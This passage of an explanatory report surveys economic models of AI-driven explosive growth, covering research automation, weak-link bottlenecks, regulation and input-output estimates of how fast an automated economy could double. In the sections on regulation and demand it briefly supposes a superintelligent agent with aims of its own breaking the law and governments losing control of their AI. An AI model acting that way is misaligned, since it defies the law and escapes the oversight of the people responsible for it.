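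Besiroglu was more optimistic on Hear This Idea. He thought growth could become explosive even if an AI worker cost around $100,000 a year to run, provided people invested enough. Few employers would pay that to replace someone on $75,000, so his claim seems to depend on the AI working around the clock. It would then cost about $24,000 a year for each 40-hour-a-week job it covered.

The formula also assumes that money turns into working machinery immediately. If three years passed between paying for a machine and its first day of production, growth in the $30,000 case would fall from 25% to about 14%.

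### A hundred million AI workers

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, Cunningham starts from the expected supply of chips instead of their earnings. He assumes 100 million AI workers in the United States, each as capable as a person, because about that many H100-equivalent chips may exist in 2030. He then assumes that their number doubles every year. Trammell and Korinek's figures suggest this is a cautious starting point. They estimate that Nvidia's chips could have supported about 10 million such workers in early 2026, if the software had existed, and that the stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. At that pace, it would support about 280 million by early 2030.

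Cunningham writes that doubling effective labour each year would raise output by a third each year, but the exponents he uses give 59%. Growth would start below that, because the country already has about 170 million human workers. Going from 100 million AIs to 200 million would expand the combined workforce by 37% and output by 23%. The 59% figure becomes a good approximation only once AIs greatly outnumber people. Capital would grow too, and Cunningham expects output to soon roughly double every year.

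He also tests the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. If actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to its potential each year (about 20 years to close half of it), the economy still nearly triples in five years, while potential output grows to 32 times its starting level. But this assumes that the supply of AI workers doesn't depend on the economy that has to build them. The fifth doubling adds 1.6 billion workers, which at $30,000 each would cost $48 trillion, more than half of what the delayed economy would then produce if it started from American output in 2024. Unless chips became much cheaper, slow adoption would probably slow the doubling too.

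### Automating research

The growth rates above need no new technology. Trammell and Korinek treat the automation of research separately because its effects are harder to predict. In the model they use,

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × R^λ

where R is the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. As long as people do the research, technology grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about one third.

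If machines do the research while people remain necessary for production, owners can buy more researchers as output rises. Output rises with technology, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of technology varies with A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each advance lets owners buy more than enough research to find the next one, and growth accelerates towards infinity. If λ is smaller, the feedback fades. If λ/β is one third and the population grows 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Technology could still advance quickly for a time while owners moved capital into research.

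Cunningham expects a much larger effect. If the research workforce grew 100% a year instead of 5%, he reasons, technology would also improve 20 times as fast. His reasoning applies a ratio measured during slow growth to conditions nobody has observed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth as something economists still need to measure.

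The ratio of one third comes from past research across the economy, and the ratio for AI research could be higher. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people entered the profession. After correcting for this, they put the ratio at about three fifths. The correction suits AI because a firm could run copies of its best researcher, so average ability need not fall as it adds more. For computer chips the ratio may be as high as 5, since chip efficiency grew about five times as fast as the research workforce, but that figure would be too high if chip makers benefited from other industries' discoveries.

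The evidence for software is close to the dividing line of 1. Trammell and Korinek cite a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that the computation needed for many AI tasks has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers grew a little more slowly, putting the ratio above 1. Besiroglu and his colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers record every proposed improvement and how much stronger it makes the program. They compared the number of tests with the computing time saved and found a ratio slightly below 1. These results can't settle whether software research alone would accelerate, because one chess program is weak evidence about AI research in general and broad averages across AI tasks cover a lot of variation.

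Some economists explain past growth in ways that imply it would not accelerate even if research were automated. If many experiments must be done one after another, adding researchers brings progress closer to its maximum speed but doesn't raise that maximum. Investors might also hold back if improvements arrived every week, because few would earn back their cost before a rival made a better product. Research may also need information that only ordinary business generates, in which case a million brilliant researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to catch up.

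Growth accelerates much more easily if production is automated as well. In Trammell and Korinek's main model, output is then proportional to capital, so better technology makes capital grow faster, and more capital allows more research. Growth becomes hyperbolic even when new ideas are very hard to find.

### Feedback between software and chips

How much research a group of AI systems can do depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip, and the efficiency of the software. Progress in any of these helps with the other two. Suppose that doubling research effort eventually produces 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.4 of a doubling in chip speed. Together these produce 1.1 doublings of research capacity, which is more than the one that started the cycle, so progress speeds up, although neither improvement would sustain acceleration alone.

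*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of research sectors that help each other in this way, and adds a second loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors causes output in the model to reach infinity within six years.

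A real economy can't do that, so the six years are best taken as a sign of strong acceleration under the chosen numbers. The other sectors need strikingly little automation. The test for acceleration is clear in theory, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* still leaves estimating it from data, with the economic loop included, to future work.

Even when the condition holds, acceleration may take a while to become obvious. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that if λ exceeds β by 0.39, software quality has to double about 8.5 times before it is improving ten times as fast. If quality was doubling once a year at the start, those doublings would take about three years and four months, with the first few taking most of that time. After one year, progress would be faster, but by much less than a factor of ten.

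### Land

The models so far include only inputs that people can manufacture. Economists often use "land" to mean inputs that people can't manufacture, including minerals and sources of energy. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in assuming that land earns a fixed share of income. If the share is 5%, doubling everything except land multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. Without better technology, diminishing returns to capital therefore stop growth, as they do with a fixed workforce, but much later.

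If technology keeps improving, output settles at a steady growth rate:

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ income share of the inputs nobody can accumulate

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. With a fixed workforce, the inputs nobody can accumulate earn about two thirds of income, so output grows 1.5% a year. Once machines can replace people, land is the only such input. If land earns 5% of income, growth rises to 20% a year, but if it earns 20%, growth rises to only 5%.

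Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today and that their share isn't clearly rising. They add that sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use. Energy use could therefore grow a great deal, but at 30% a year it would match that sunlight in about 32 years.

Land's share of income might not stay fixed, though. If other inputs can't easily replace energy and minerals, the share going to energy and minerals will rise as machines multiply. Eventually, output could grow only as fast as people or AI systems learned to get more from each tonne of material and each square metre of land. Estimates suggest that other inputs can't easily replace energy within a few years but can do so more easily over decades, so resources would probably restrict a sudden boom more than a gradual one. Trammell and Korinek still expect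 growth to accelerate for a substantial period before resources limit it, if both production and research are automated soon.

Adding land to the models also changes what can happen to wages. In the simplest models without land, an increase in the number of machines leaves wages unchanged or raises them, because machines make at least some human skills more valuable. In models with land, people and machines compete for a resource that neither can increase, so wages can fall even while total output grows rapidly.

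### More capable workers

All these results need only machine workers of human ability. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that even a machine for duplicating people would do.

A production function can represent a better worker only as several ordinary ones. If an AI did the work of ten people and still cost $30,000, the function would treat this as a fall in price to $3,000 per worker, which would multiply the output from each dollar of capital by 4.6. A tenfold improvement in technology would multiply it by ten, because it would make the equipment more productive too. By this measure, cheaper robots and better factories would add more to growth than cleverer staff using the old equipment.

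But some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary workers. A thousand competent chemists might never find a reaction that one exceptional chemist would think of, in which case no number of them would be equivalent to her. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a related criticism of the standard models of AI progress, which descend from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. These models measure all research in units of efficiency, so they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges the same difficulty with its measure of software quality, which combines reductions in the cost of running AI with improvements in what AI can do.

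More capable systems might also change the exponents. Trammell and Korinek suggest that one large, well-connected system could waste less effort than many separate brains, which would raise λ. A system that could consider many ideas at once might find useful combinations that people miss, which would lower β. Nobody has measured either effect, but even small changes could matter because acceleration depends on which exponent is larger.

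These models assume machines that can do the physical work of an economy, and no such machines exist yet. A superintelligent agent might contribute most before the models fully apply, by helping to invent those machines sooner.

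## Slow tasks, regulation and demand as limits on growth

Growth explodes in these models because machines can do everything people do at work. If people still had to do a few tasks, growth would depend on those tasks, and economists who assume this usually forecast much slower growth. People might keep a task because no machine can do it, because the law requires a person, or because customers want one.

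### A two-task economy

Imagine an economy that only designs houses and builds them. Half the workers do each job, and the two tasks count equally. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a is the amount of designing and b the amount of building. When both are 1, output is 1. An AI that makes designs ten times as plentiful raises output to 1.82, and one that makes them a hundred times as plentiful raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited designs only double output, because 1/a can't fall below zero. Building is now the weak link. If all the designers retrain as builders, b rises to 2 and output to 4. Growth then stops until someone automates building as well.

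The gains depend heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output with unlimited designs | Output once the designers build |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 |

At an elasticity of 0, extra designs are useless until there are more builders. Clancy was describing this case when he said automating half of all research tasks would eventually double the speed of progress. At 0.9, plentiful designs make up for scarce builders so well that the limit hardly matters.

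The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have applied this reasoning to the American economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the gain when the tasks that earn a share s of all income become unlimited and nothing else changes:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software earns about 2% of American income, so unlimited software would raise output by only 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. If human cognitive work earns a third of income, making it unlimited would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level at 0.75.

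Holding everything else fixed assumes that all the former office workers stay idle. If they took the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would double instead of rising by half, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and counting physical labour and capital as the other two thirds of income.

The size of the last human task matters too. Suppose people did twenty equally important tasks and AI took over nineteen. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would be 400 times as high once everyone had moved to the twentieth. An economy growing 30% a year would take 23 years to get there, so a weak link can still allow two decades of explosive growth. The real increase in output would be smaller, because many people would do the last task poorly and machines already do much of the work.

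### Cost disease and the O-ring

A weak link also becomes more expensive. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did when the piece was written. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere to keep people entering the profession, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the two-task economy, builders earn half of all income at first, but 91% when designs become ten times as plentiful and nobody changes jobs. As spending shifts towards the slow task, growth in the whole economy falls towards the growth rate of that task.

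Computers fit the pattern. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that all this computing power hasn't made people proportionally more productive because a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence about machines that wait for instructions, but weaker evidence about a system that could choose the matrix itself.

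Michael Kremer, whose population model links more people to more ideas, described a different sort of weak link in his 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a product takes ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If workers get each step right 90% of the time, only 35% of the products work. If AI does nine steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth, 90% of the products work, and every failure comes from the person's step. Hiring more people of the same ability won't raise that figure, because the model assumes that extra workers can't make up for a lack of skill.

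Doing the tenth step reliably also becomes more valuable. When people did every step, raising its success rate from 90% to 99% would have added 3.5 percentage points to the share of working products. Once AI does the other nine steps, the same improvement adds 9 points. An employer would therefore pay more for a very reliable person at that step, and would gain more from replacing an unreliable one with a machine. So the O-ring model explains both why some human work could become very well paid and why firms would work hardest to automate that work.

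### How much past growth came from automation

To project the effects of AI, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over work in the past. No official statistics record this, so they asked ChatGPT. For each industry, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could do in principle and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

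Each time that happens, people can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises what each worker contributes. This effect is large enough to explain all the measured growth in workers' contribution since 1950, without people getting any better at the tasks themselves. The two economists suggest that a graduate without a computer probably writes essays no better today than in 1950. The rest of productivity growth must then have come from machines, which would have had to improve at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

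The share of past growth that this attributes to automation depends on how automation's contribution is defined. One answer is zero, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing and the gains come later as the machine improves. But if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. An earlier draft put that loss at 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of growth at "around half".

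All but the first of these answers depend on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people would shrink to 0.1. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and warn that the numbers will probably change.

### A slow explosion

In the paper's model of the future, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some of the tasks in research. Higher output then pays for more research. In the January draft, growth speeds up slowly for at least 75 years. Output per person is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. Growth eventually becomes infinite, though a rough formula in the draft puts that 178 years away.

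In the draft of March 2026, Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, citing the same survey of past studies for both values. Income is now 13% higher in 2060, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. In the main case, growth no longer explodes but rises toward a steady 19% a year, so slowly that nobody alive today would see that rate.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

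Φ = (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth rate of output

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. For private business, 0.5% plus 1.43 times 1.7%, divided by growth of 3%, gives about 1. The January elasticity put Φ at 1.4 and the March one puts it at 0.95, so a change well within the range of published estimates decides whether growth explodes. The next 40 years look much the same either way.

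The March draft also has a faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this simulation starts around 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual trend. Its dates are better read as the number of years after machines everywhere begin to improve that fast, which hasn't happened yet.

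There may already be a newer version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, mentions a scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere" in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

The forecast in the January draft depends heavily on research productivity. If AI gave research productivity a one-time increase of 25%, output in 2040 would be 22% higher instead of 4%. A general superintelligent agent would presumably increase it by far more. The 4% figure assumes that automation continues at its historical pace, but it has become well known without that condition. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses it to illustrate the gap between the two groups, which he attributes largely to how seriously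 economists take weak links.

### Which tasks, and for how long?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They mainly complain that critics name a limit without saying how much growth it would allow. To answer them, a critic would have to name the task machines can't do, its share of the economy, and how poorly other tasks can substitute for it.

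They also note that a bottleneck usually leaves room for a large one-time gain, and that growth is fast if this gain comes quickly. The fourfold gain in the two-task economy amounts to 2.8% a year over 50 years but 32% a year over five. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if machines take over tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as whether there is a bottleneck.

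Jones and Tonetti meet part of this challenge by giving an elasticity and a rate of automation. They are less specific about the tasks. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades are calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A general superintelligent agent would be good at negotiating by definition, and could direct the rewiring if it had a capable robot, but spectators want to watch people play sport.

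Restrepo asks whether a task like that would slow anything else down. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. His likely examples are producing energy, growing food, moving goods and doing science. He calls work supplementary if the economy could leave it at a fixed amount while everything else grew, and his examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and academic economics.

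He assumes that enough computing power can do any job, with robots where necessary, and that computing power grows without limit. If people kept one bottleneck task for themselves, its value would rise as everything else became plentiful, until it was worth using almost any amount of computing power to do it. So machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power, and growth doesn't become infinite even if AI also does the research.

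This result concerns the long run, and Restrepo's figures suggest how long that might be. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a range of 10^15 to 10^18 for one brain. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to double between 13 and 23 times, which would take 11 to 19 years if it doubled every ten months, as the stock of AI chips recently has. Restrepo and the two Stanford economists disagree less than they seem to, because he assumes that every task can be automated at some finite cost, and growth also explodes in their model if machines can take over every task.

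In the weak-link argument, the economy is a single chain. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, an essay from January 2026, argues that a group of industries which mostly supply each other could outgrow the rest. Mines, power stations and robot factories might double every year while hospitals and schools carried on as before. The fast group would be limited only by what it had to buy from outside. A reader objected that nearly every product is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a hypothetical colony in the Australian outback would have to make almost everything itself.

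The computer industry grew much faster than the rest of the economy for decades, but it sold most of its products to slower industries, and its share of income fell. To keep growing much faster than the rest of the economy, a group of industries would have to be its own main customer. Economists could use input-output tables to estimate how much robot factories would still need from other industries.

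### Regulation and rivalry

A law can create a weak link even where machines could do the work. If a doctor must sign every prescription and an engineer every building plan, their signatures limit output however capable the AI is. In the two-task economy, a ban on robot builders would hold the gain to fourfold while it lasted. Rules that only cause delays can also slow growth. In the earlier example of machine workers at $30,000 each, a three-year wait between paying for a machine and using it cut growth from 25% a year to about 14%. Waiting for a permit slows growth as much as an equally long wait for construction.

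Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation, whether from fear of AI or from ordinary politics, could be enough to prevent a tenfold increase in growth. They doubt that restrictions would last, because that would generally take worldwide coordination and control over a great many people. Developing advanced AI would also be very profitable, and better algorithms and chips keep making it cheaper to train.

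Competition between states strengthens their case. Suppose countries that produce 95% of world output held their growth to 3% a year, while the rest allowed 30%. The faster group would match the slower group's output in about 13 years. Governments in the slower group would worry about their military position long before then, and some would relax their rules.

But that calculation assumes the fast group is self-sufficient. If it had to import chips, machine tools or metals, the other countries could refuse to sell. The outback objection therefore helps anyone who wants to restrain growth, because the harder it is for a few industries to separate from the rest of the economy, the more power outsiders have over them.

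The point about falling training costs also applies better to software than to factories. Nobody can hide a thousand square kilometres of solar panels and robot plants the way they could hide a trained AI model on a disk, and whoever builds them needs land, roads and usually a government's consent. An agreement to limit an industrial explosion would therefore be easier to check than one to limit an intelligence explosion. Whether governments would want such an agreement depends on whether they fear falling behind a rival more than losing control of their own AI. Two rivals that both feared losing control would each have a reason to slow down if the other did.

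All of this assumes that whoever runs the factories obeys the law. A superintelligent agent with its own aims might break it, and owners who became rich enough might get it changed.

### Who would want the output

At 30% growth a year, output would be 14 times as high after ten years, and people might not want 14 times as much of everything. For a while, growth wouldn't require them to, because most of the output in an industrial explosion is more factories, power stations and chips, which other producers buy.

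Falling wages would reduce what workers can buy, but the income from production still goes to someone. If it goes to the owners of machines, they can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes, and growth continues as long as they do one of these. An agent pursuing large goals of its own, or two states in an arms race, could keep demand growing without any consumers.

People might also refuse what machines make. Erdil and Besiroglu think those who raise this objection underestimate how good the AI is supposed to be. Restrepo makes a similar argument about the "human touch" of a therapist or a nurse. He asks whether parents would really insist on a human doctor if an AI could diagnose and treat their sick child better than any doctor. He assumes that AI can make up for the missing human touch with extra computing. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well,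 but less so for a football match or a friend's company, where the person is part of what people want.

Human services wouldn't stop the rest of the economy from growing, but they could reduce measured growth, which weights each sector by its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on human services that don't grow, and everything else grows 30% a year, measured output grows 24%. If they spend 80% on human services, it grows only 6%, even though everything else grows just as fast. An industrial explosion in a satisfied population might therefore barely meet Clancy and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, or not meet it at all.

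### Why forecasts differ so much

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. Estimates of this kind multiply the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work, so they are sensitive to both inputs. If AI cut costs by 14% on 5% of all work, productivity would rise by 0.7% in total. If it cut them by 28% on a quarter of all work, the gain would be 7%, ten times as large.

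Later forecasts are even further apart. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, with the strongest boost in the early 2030s. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a much higher estimate by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who used technology companies' spending on data centres to infer how much growth those companies must expect.

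| Forecast | Effect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Under 0.1 points a year for a decade | AI saves a little on a small part of today's work |
| Arnon | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 | Generative AI substantially affects 40% of today's economy |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 points a year for a decade | Acemoglu's approach with different data |
| Jones and Tonetti, main case | Income 13% higher by 2060 | Automation continues as it has since 1950 |
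| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Growth near 10% a year by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
| Wachter and Wachter | Output 5 to 58 points higher by 2030 | Companies invest in data centres until the next one would earn no profit |
| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Automation comes much sooner than in the Stanford model |

The low forecasts estimate how much AI will cut the cost of some of today's tasks. They assume that investment can't multiply the number of workers and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Those assumptions are reasonable for the chatbots of 2024, but the forecasts don't cover a general superintelligent agent, so Acemoglu's figure isn't evidence about what such an agent would do. The Wachters' estimate shows only what companies seem to believe, and investors in railways and telecoms have been badly wrong before.

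Recent American data don't yet favour either end of the table. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the past decade, but he wants more data before calling it a trend (Fortune, 2026). Syverson (2026) calculates that a lasting rise in annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% would leave output per person 7% higher after ten years, about the size of Aghion and Bunel's estimate. He calls that substantial but "hardly unprecedented", because productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Several more years like 2025 would make the lowest forecasts hard to defend, but they might not show whether growth was repeating the last computer boom or starting a much faster acceleration.

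## Input-output estimates of how fast an automated economy could double

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of online posts, concludes that a fully automated economy could double about once a year with the production methods of 2017. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated how quickly machines, buildings and power stations could make more of themselves if no job needed a person. Most growth forecasts instead start with today's economy and estimate how much AI would add. The main figures below come from Binder's May 2026 revision, which changed how he treated robots and computing and gave somewhat lower growth rates.

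### An economy with one good

Imagine an economy that produces a single good, which serves both as raw material and as equipment. Making one unit uses up *a* units of the good. It also takes a stock of *b* units of equipment for every unit made per year, and a fraction *d* of the equipment wears out each year. If people consume nothing and turn everything left over into equipment, the growth rate is

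g = (1 − a)/b − d

With a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and d = 0.08, g is 0.75 a year, so output doubles in 11 months. If production needed twice as much equipment, g would fall to 0.34 and output would double in two years.

When an economy makes several goods, its growth rate also depends on their proportions. Suppose building a machine takes half a tonne of steel. A steel mill needs two machines for every tonne it makes per year, and a workshop needs one machine for every machine it makes per year. To make one more machine a year, the economy needs two new machines, one in the workshop and one at the mill. If nothing wears out, the growth rate is 0.5 a year, but only when mills and workshops have equal numbers of machines. An economy with nearly all its machines in mills would grow more slowly until it had built more workshops.

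### From Leontief's tables to a growth rate

Wassily Leontief, the economist who compared workers with horses, developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. His tables list what goes into each industry's output, such as the electricity and ore needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an article for general readers. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

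Binder uses the latest detailed American input-output tables, which cover 2017, to find what each of 398 industries uses up per dollar of output. He adds the equipment and buildings each industry needs, using official accounts that divide capital into about 60 types, and matches each type to the industry that makes it. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4%. He also includes the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms rely on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

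Every good then has to satisfy the same balance:

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × stock of the good in use as capital

With consumption and exports at zero, the model is (I − A − D)v = gBv, where v gives the proportions of the industries and the matrices A, D and B give the requirements for inputs, replacement and capital. Only one growth rate g lets every industry produce a positive amount and expand at the same pace. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, the equivalent for 398 industries of g in the one-good formula.

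The rate also depends on how many hours factories run, because adding a second shift gets more output from the same machines. Binder uses government surveys to compare several levels of operation. The most useful are the current level, "emergency utilisation" (staffing around the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance) and a theoretical maximum with no stops. He expects robot factories to fall between the last two.

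### Robots and computing in place of workers

Binder adds two industries to replace workers, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every other industry buys computing in proportion to the labour it now uses, and robots in proportion to its physical labour.

He prices a robot at $30,000. Humanoid robots now generally cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they use much the same parts as cars and could become far cheaper in mass production. A robot that worked almost all the time would replace about four employees. At $30 an hour it would do $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

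For computing, Binder uses the same central estimate of the brain's speed as Besiroglu, about 10^15 operations a second. A server with eight H100 chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and could replace about 130 people working normal hours. Those people together earn around $9 million a year, so the server would pay for itself in under three weeks. Wages would fall if such servers became common, but that wouldn't change Binder's growth rates, because he uses today's wages only to work out how much labour each industry needs.

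The table shows the yearly growth rate as he adds each cost in turn.

| Costs included so far | Current hours | Emergency utilisation | Running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

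If people consume none of the output, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency utilisation and in 9 months running non-stop. If they consume part of it, doubling takes 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively. The underlying growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.59 means output is 80% higher after a year.

In the economy behind these figures, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. Robots and data centres together would account for only 2%, because reproducing the economy mostly means making ordinary machines, metals and buildings.

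Robots and computing are so small a share that their cost hardly affects the central estimate. But if robots cost ten times as much and each worker needed ten times as much computing, Binder's figures show growth at emergency utilisation falling from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling would take a year and a half instead of about ten months. That is a drop in growth of more than 40%, though his article says a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. A rough extrapolation from his figures suggests that a hundredfold increase in both would leave growth below 10% a year. An increase that large is not a remote possibility for computing, since the plausible range for the brain's speed spans a factor of 10,000.

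Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considered unreliable, the average growth rate was 0.54 a year. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39, and the rate for the United States was 0.54 instead of 0.61. An annual doubling is therefore not specific to the American tables, though the countries have similar industrial methods and accounting practices.

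Much of the gap between this result and the forecast from the simpler growth models comes from the share of output that people reinvest. In the earlier example of machine workers at $30,000 each, the economy grew 25% a year with 40% of output invested. If people invested everything, the same formula would give about 79% a year, the same as Binder's figure before mining costs and delays. The exact match is a coincidence, because the two calculations treat working hours and equipment differently.

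### How far the ores would stretch

As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment to extract each tonne. Binder tests how much this matters by multiplying the capital that mines and wells require. The growth rates below assume emergency utilisation, before accounting for delays and consumption, and start from 0.79.

| Type of extraction | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
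|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Iron is the most important metal in a fast-growing economy, and there is plenty of it. Even the poorest ores that miners use today contain about half as much iron as the richest, so an economy ten times as large as today's would need at most 1.4 times as much capital to produce each tonne of iron.

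Copper is harder to obtain. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain 0.37% copper and each tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital to produce as it does today. In an economy ten times the present size, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much capital.

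At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Builders could use aluminium instead for most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it.

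Some scarce metals have no good substitute. Strong motor magnets that run hot need dysprosium, a rare-earth element, and magnets without rare earths are far weaker. To get more dysprosium, miners have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths, which may have no buyers.

Binder concludes that mineral ores would slow growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. That seems reasonable until the economy is about ten times its present size, which is as far as his estimates go. But an economy that doubled every 1.2 years would reach that size in four years, and copper would then be close to the point where costs jump. He wrote the appendices containing these estimates with heavy help from AI and calls them less polished than the rest.

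The Foundation for American Innovation's essay includes the objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce thirty times today's GDP. Binder's figures for copper and oil support this, but he thinks an economy would switch to aluminium and electricity before shortages stopped it. He calculates growth with production methods held fixed, but his case for growth continuing through many doublings requires those methods to change.

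### Oil and the electric grid

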